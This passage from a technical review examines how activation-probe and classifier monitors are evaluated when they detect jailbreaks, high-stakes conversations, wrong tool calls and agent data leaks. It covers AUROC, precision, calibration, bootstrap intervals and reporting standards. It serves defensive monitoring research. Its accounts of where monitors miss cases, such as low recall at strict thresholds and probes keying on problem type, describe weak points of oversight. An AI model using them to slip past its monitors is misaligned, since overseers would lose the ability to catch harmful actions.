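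A first-stage rate of 5.5% is tolerable because a false flag there only triggers an extra check. The operator can set the threshold low to keep recall high, which matters because the second stage checks only what the first stage flags. The system's precision can't be calculated from its refusal rate of 0.05%, since some of the 500 refusals may have been correct. But if harmful requests are rare, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. People paid to attack the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, so the low refusal rate does not seem to come from letting most attacks through.

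Adding a second detector helped in Cunningham and colleagues' test but brought no measurable gain in Raghav's. One difference is how the detectors' results were combined. Raghav required both detectors to flag the same call, so a correct flag from one was lost if the other missed it. Cunningham and colleagues average the two scores for escalated exchanges, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, so a high score from one can make up for a lower score from the other. Their probe and classifier also ranked jailbreak attempts less alike than two text classifiers did, which suggests that the probe and classifier make somewhat different mistakes.

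It is less clear how well this would work for plans. In both misuse systems, the harmful request or reply is already in the text when the second stage reads it. When a flag concerns an agent's next action, the agent has not yet written that action, so the second stage must either make its own prediction or wait for the draft. Waiting loses most of the lead time, but it can show whether the flag was correct if the draft is a tool call or message that software can inspect before it takes effect. Raghav suggests a low per-call threshold to trigger such checks and a much higher per-episode threshold to halt the agent.

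## How detection performance is measured and reported

Papers on activation readers measure performance in several ways, and a reader can do well on one measure but badly on another. For instance, one of Gao's AgentDojo monitors had a high AUROC but detected nothing at the 5% threshold.

### What each measure captures

AUROC is the chance that a reader scores a random case with the event above a random case without it. It also equals the reader's average recall across all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, with every rate weighted equally. Rates below 1% therefore contribute at most 0.01 to the score, although they may be the only ones an operator can tolerate when the event is rare. A reader that detects no events until its false-positive rate reaches 1% can still have an AUROC of 0.99.

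The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it (AUPRC) averages precision over all levels of recall. When events are rare, AUPRC is more sensitive than AUROC to false flags, because it compares them with the correct flags instead of with the much larger number of cases without the event. But each curve applies to only one base rate. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so an AUPRC of 0.6 is poor if half the cases contain the event and excellent if one in 1,000 does.

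Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to what an operator needs. It is the share of events a reader catches when it flags, say, 1% of harmless cases. Researchers often use the test labels to set the threshold for that 1%, but an operator doesn't have those labels. The measure also doesn't include the base rate, so it isn't enough to calculate precision.

The Brier score and the calibration error both evaluate stated probabilities. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, but for rare events almost any reader that gives low probabilities scores close to zero. If one case in 1,000 contains the event, a reader that always gives a probability of 0.001 has a Brier score of about 0.001.

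To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort cases into bins by stated probability. They take the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, then average the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. A low calibration error can hide large errors in the cases that raise flags. Suppose a reader gives 990 runs a probability of 0.01, and about 1% of them contain the event. It gives the other ten runs a probability of 0.9, but only one of them contains the event. The calibration error is only about 0.008, because the ten runs with the gap of 0.8 make up just 1% of the total.

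The table compares each measure with the score of a reader that has no information about individual cases and always outputs the base rate b. For recall, this reader flags cases at random.

| Measure | Score without information | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | Performance at the threshold in use |
| AUPRC | b | Precision at any other base rate |
| Recall at a fixed false-positive rate | The fixed rate itself | Precision, and whether the threshold works on new data |
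| Brier score | b(1 − b) | Which cases the errors fall on |
| Calibration error | 0 | Whether the reader can tell cases apart |

### One test set, different winners

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) scored several predictors on all five measures. They used physics problems, each in four versions that differ only in a detail irrelevant to the answer, such as the laboratory's floor area. A problem counts as sensitive if the probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigns to the correct answer falls by a factor of about 1.65 or more between the first version and another. The main test set had 70 sensitive problems and 65 stable ones.

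One predictor was a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, averaged over the four versions. Another was a classifier trained on the same labels, using only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over possible tokens. The study doesn't test whether plans can be decoded, because its labels measure how much the model's confidence varies between prompts rather than what the model will write.

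| Predictor | AUROC | AUPRC | Brier score | Calibration error | Missed at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.760 | 0.729 | 0.204 | 0.104 | 71.4% |
| Entropy | 0.727 | 0.755 | 0.214 | 0.091 | 64.3% |
| Nine features without activations | 0.705 | 0.699 | 0.229 | 0.106 | 85.7% |
| The same nine features plus activations | 0.772 | 0.755 | 0.224 | 0.171 | 71.4% |

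The probe beats entropy on AUROC and the Brier score, while entropy does better on the other three measures. At a 10% false-positive rate, an operator who chose the probe for its AUROC would catch 20 of the 70 sensitive problems, compared with 25 for entropy. Adding activations to the nine features gave the highest AUROC in the table but also the worst calibration error.

The data can't show whether the probe or entropy is better. Their AUROCs differ by 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141), and a difference of five problems in 70 could easily be due to chance. The calibration errors are also uncertain, because each of the ten bins contains only about 13 problems on average. Another run of the probe gave a calibration error of 0.093 instead of 0.104, almost the same as entropy's 0.091.

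Gao found a similar reversal when predicting refusals. Training a probe to rank cases well only at false-positive rates up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold for a target false-positive rate of 10%, recall rose from 78% to 81% and the actual false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao treats this finding as exploratory because the test results were already known. A version aimed at a 5% false-positive rate made recall worse.

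### A high AUROC with fewer than half the cases caught

A larger test shows how far recall at a strict threshold can fall below what AUROC suggests. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They used about 8,000 synthetic examples for training and six other datasets for testing. These probes don't read plans either, because the label describes the conversation rather than what the model will do.

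Their best probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916, close to the 0.929 that Llama-3.3-70B reached when prompted to classify the conversations itself. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

Even the 43% figure may overstate how well the probe would perform in use. The researchers discarded conversations whose stakes were ambiguous and balanced the test sets so that half of the cases were high-stakes. With that balance, about 98% of the probe's flags would be correct. If only one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, about 4% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates. Including the ambiguous conversations would probably raise the error rates too. For example, the probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers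 removed the word "emergency".

A 1% false-positive rate is also hard to measure on a small dataset. The smallest of the six test sets has 86 conversations, about 43 of them low-stakes, so a single false alarm produces a rate of 2.3%.

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither their probes nor most of the other monitors could work alone where false positives directly affect users. They recommend the probe as a first filter because it needs about a million times less computation than comparable language-model monitors. In their summary of the work, they report that 32 labelled examples from the intended setting raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97.

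Adding activations can also raise recall substantially while raising AUROC only slightly. Gao tested monitors on high-stakes inputs from the same project, with thresholds set beforehand to target a 5% false-positive rate. Adding activations to a classifier that used only words raised AUROC from 0.940 to 0.957 and recall from 38% to 64%, a gain of 26 percentage points (interval 15 to 43).

Both monitors flagged fewer than 1% of low-stakes inputs, far below the target. Gao had only 69 low-stakes cases for calibration, so the threshold had to be the highest score among them. Recall at a threshold fixed in advance therefore depends on the amount of calibration data as well as on how well the reader works.

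### Results without a threshold

Some studies emphasise measures that require no threshold. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes to detect wrong tool calls, such as those with an incorrect value or a missing argument. They tested 18 models on 750 tasks each and excluded those with high error rates from the probe analysis. The probes read the last token of the finished call, so they detect errors the model has already written.

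The main results are AUROC scores, which were above 0.80 for most models at most layers. According to an appendix, probes on the later layers of models with 70 billion parameters would have to flag about 34% of correct calls on average to catch 90% of wrong ones. For models with about eight billion parameters, they would have to flag 50% to 60% of correct calls.

The large models made errors on about 11% of their calls. With 90% recall and a 34% false-positive rate, about a quarter of the flags would be correct. That precision might be acceptable if a flag only triggers an automatic check of the arguments, but an operator couldn't have calculated it from the AUROC. The estimate is rough because each large model made only about 25 errors in the test data.

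Yeats and colleagues also report AUPRC divided by the base rate, to allow comparisons between models that make errors at different rates. But the maximum of this measure depends on the model's error rate. A perfect probe scores about 6 for a model that makes errors on 16% of calls and about 11 for one that makes errors on 9%. Large models scored about 2 points higher than small ones, and some of that difference probably reflects their lower error rates.

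AUROC does not depend on the base rate, but it depends on which errors a model makes. In one comparison, probes reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.72 to 0.83 on Hermes-3, a version of the same base model trained for tool use. Yeats and colleagues cite this as evidence of a link between training and probe performance. However, 37% of the Llama model's calls contained an argument of the wrong data type, compared with 5% of Hermes-3's. If such errors are easy to recognise, the difference in AUROC may be due more to the types of error than to the models' activations.

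### Comparing readers fairly

A probe can rank cases well just by recognising each one's type. Mishra and colleagues tested a probe on 15 problems that they built after training it. Ten problems state a quantity in different units, and eight of these were sensitive. The other five contain an irrelevant number in the same unit as the answer, and two of these were sensitive. The AUROC was 0.820, so the probe correctly ranked 41 of the 50 (10 × 5) pairs of one sensitive and one stable problem.

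The probe mostly gave the first kind of problem higher scores than the second. Of the 50 pairs, 28 contain problems of different kinds, and the probe ranked 26 of those correctly. It ranked only 15 of the 22 same-kind pairs (68%) correctly. A rule that scored problems only by kind, with the first kind higher, would already have an AUROC of 0.70.

Raghav compares each leaking call only with harmless calls from the same scenario and round. Leaks tended to come early, so without this restriction, a rule that rated early rounds as risky would have done well. With it, any score that depends only on the scenario and round has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Each scenario-and-round group counts in proportion to its number of leaking calls, and groups with only one kind of call drop out. An operator who uses one threshold for every scenario still needs the overall counts, because harmless calls may score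 higher in some scenarios than in others.

The split between training and test data also affects measured performance. Raghav trained on five scenarios, tested on the sixth and repeated this for all six, so the probe could not succeed by memorising the details of one scenario. Mishra and colleagues kept all four versions of a problem on the same side of the split, but 71% of the test problems shared a template with training problems. When they held out one area of physics at a time, the AUROC was 0.750, but it averaged 0.734 with shuffled labels. Shuffled labels would normally give about 0.5, so the 0.750 is not evidence that the probe works in a new area.

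Comparing a probe with text methods shows whether activations add anything, but those methods can be too easy to beat. Mishra and colleagues' probe beat a classifier based on the words of the prompt by 0.11 and an untrained language-model judge by 0.28, but it beat entropy by only 0.03. They recommend comparing a probe with the least compute-intensive method that could explain its accuracy, trained on the same labels.

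McKenzie and colleagues also report that their probe far outperformed a classifier based on word statistics. But before training either one, they removed examples that a similar classifier could label from telltale words alone. This was a sensible way to stop the probe from relying on such words, but it also removed the examples most useful to the word-based classifier. Raghav did more to favour the text baseline, training two versions on the same calls as the probe and reporting the better one.

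An accuracy figure also needs a baseline. In Yeats and colleagues' study, a detector that never flagged an error would be 91% accurate on the best tool-calling model.

Finally, researchers have to choose the threshold, the layer and the definition of success before they see the test results. Mishra and colleagues' 0.760 is the best result from 28 layers on the same problems, and they note that its interval doesn't account for that selection. Raghav instead chose the layer using only training episodes. For gpt-oss-20b, Raghav also committed the analysis plan, the threshold and the success criterion to a public repository before collecting the test episodes. The Qwen3-32B test was less strict because Raghav had already scored the test episodes in an earlier version of the work, though he did not use them to fit the probe or set its per-call threshold.

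### How certain a measured rate is

Because calls from the same episode are not independent, Raghav calculates intervals by resampling groups of related episodes, a method known as a cluster bootstrap. The simplest version treats each episode as a group:

1. Draw episodes at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Calculate the measure on all the calls in those episodes.
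3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two predictors, researchers score both on the same draws and calculate an interval for the difference between their scores. A draw with many hard problems tends to lower both scores, and much of that shared variation cancels out in the difference. Mishra and colleagues made this comparison with 10,000 draws of whole problems.

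Treating calls as independent can make a result look much more certain than it is. The probe flagged 77 of the 1,407 calls in Raghav's refusing Qwen3-32B episodes, or 5.5%. If those calls were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4.3% to 6.7%. But they came from 51 episodes, with about 28 calls in each. If m is the number of calls per episode and ρ the correlation between flags in the same episode, the variance grows by a factor of roughly

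1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If we assume a correlation of 0.1, the factor is about 3.7. The 1,407 calls would then carry as much information as 384 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 3.2%–7.7%.

Recall is usually even less certain because tests contain few events to detect. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82%. Even if those calls were independent, the 95% interval would be about 67% to 91%.

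Resampling fails when a test contains no false alarms, because every resample also contains none and the interval shrinks to zero. Gao's formula for the size of a calibration set, solved for the false-positive rate, gives an upper limit instead. With no false alarms in n independent harmless cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate f is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a monitor raises no false alarms in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, Gao's main activation monitor raised no false alarms at the 5% threshold on 75 AgentDojo tasks with a harmless attempt, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 4%.

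A reader for rare events is hard to verify because the test needs so many harmless cases. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a reader with the recall of Raghav's probe needs a false-positive rate of about 0.008% for half its flags to be correct. By the rule, showing that the rate is below 0.008% takes roughly 37,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. If one false alarm occurs, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the test needs about 59,000 cases.

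These cases must be independent and harmless. If researchers take them from ordinary traffic with a base rate of one in 10,000, about four of the 37,000 will contain the event, so someone has to check each flag before counting it as a false alarm. The limit applies only to traffic like the test cases.

### What to report

Gao lists eight things that a claim about an alarm must specify, including the cost of the alarm and the information available to the method it is compared with. None of Gao's own four tests met the full standard for a valid alarm. For false alarms in particular, a report should state:

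- the event, defined precisely enough that two people would label the same output in the same way
- the window within which the event has to follow the flag
- the unit that counts as one case, such as a token, a call or an episode
- the base rate in the test data, and an estimate for the intended use
- the source of the benign cases, and whether they include permitted versions of the event
- the rule for setting the threshold, and the data used to set it
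- the counts in all four cells: events flagged, events missed, harmless cases flagged and harmless cases not flagged
- intervals that treat related calls as one group, or the rule of three if there were no false alarms
- the results of baselines on the same cases, including a trained text classifier and the most common outcome
- the lead time between the reading and the event
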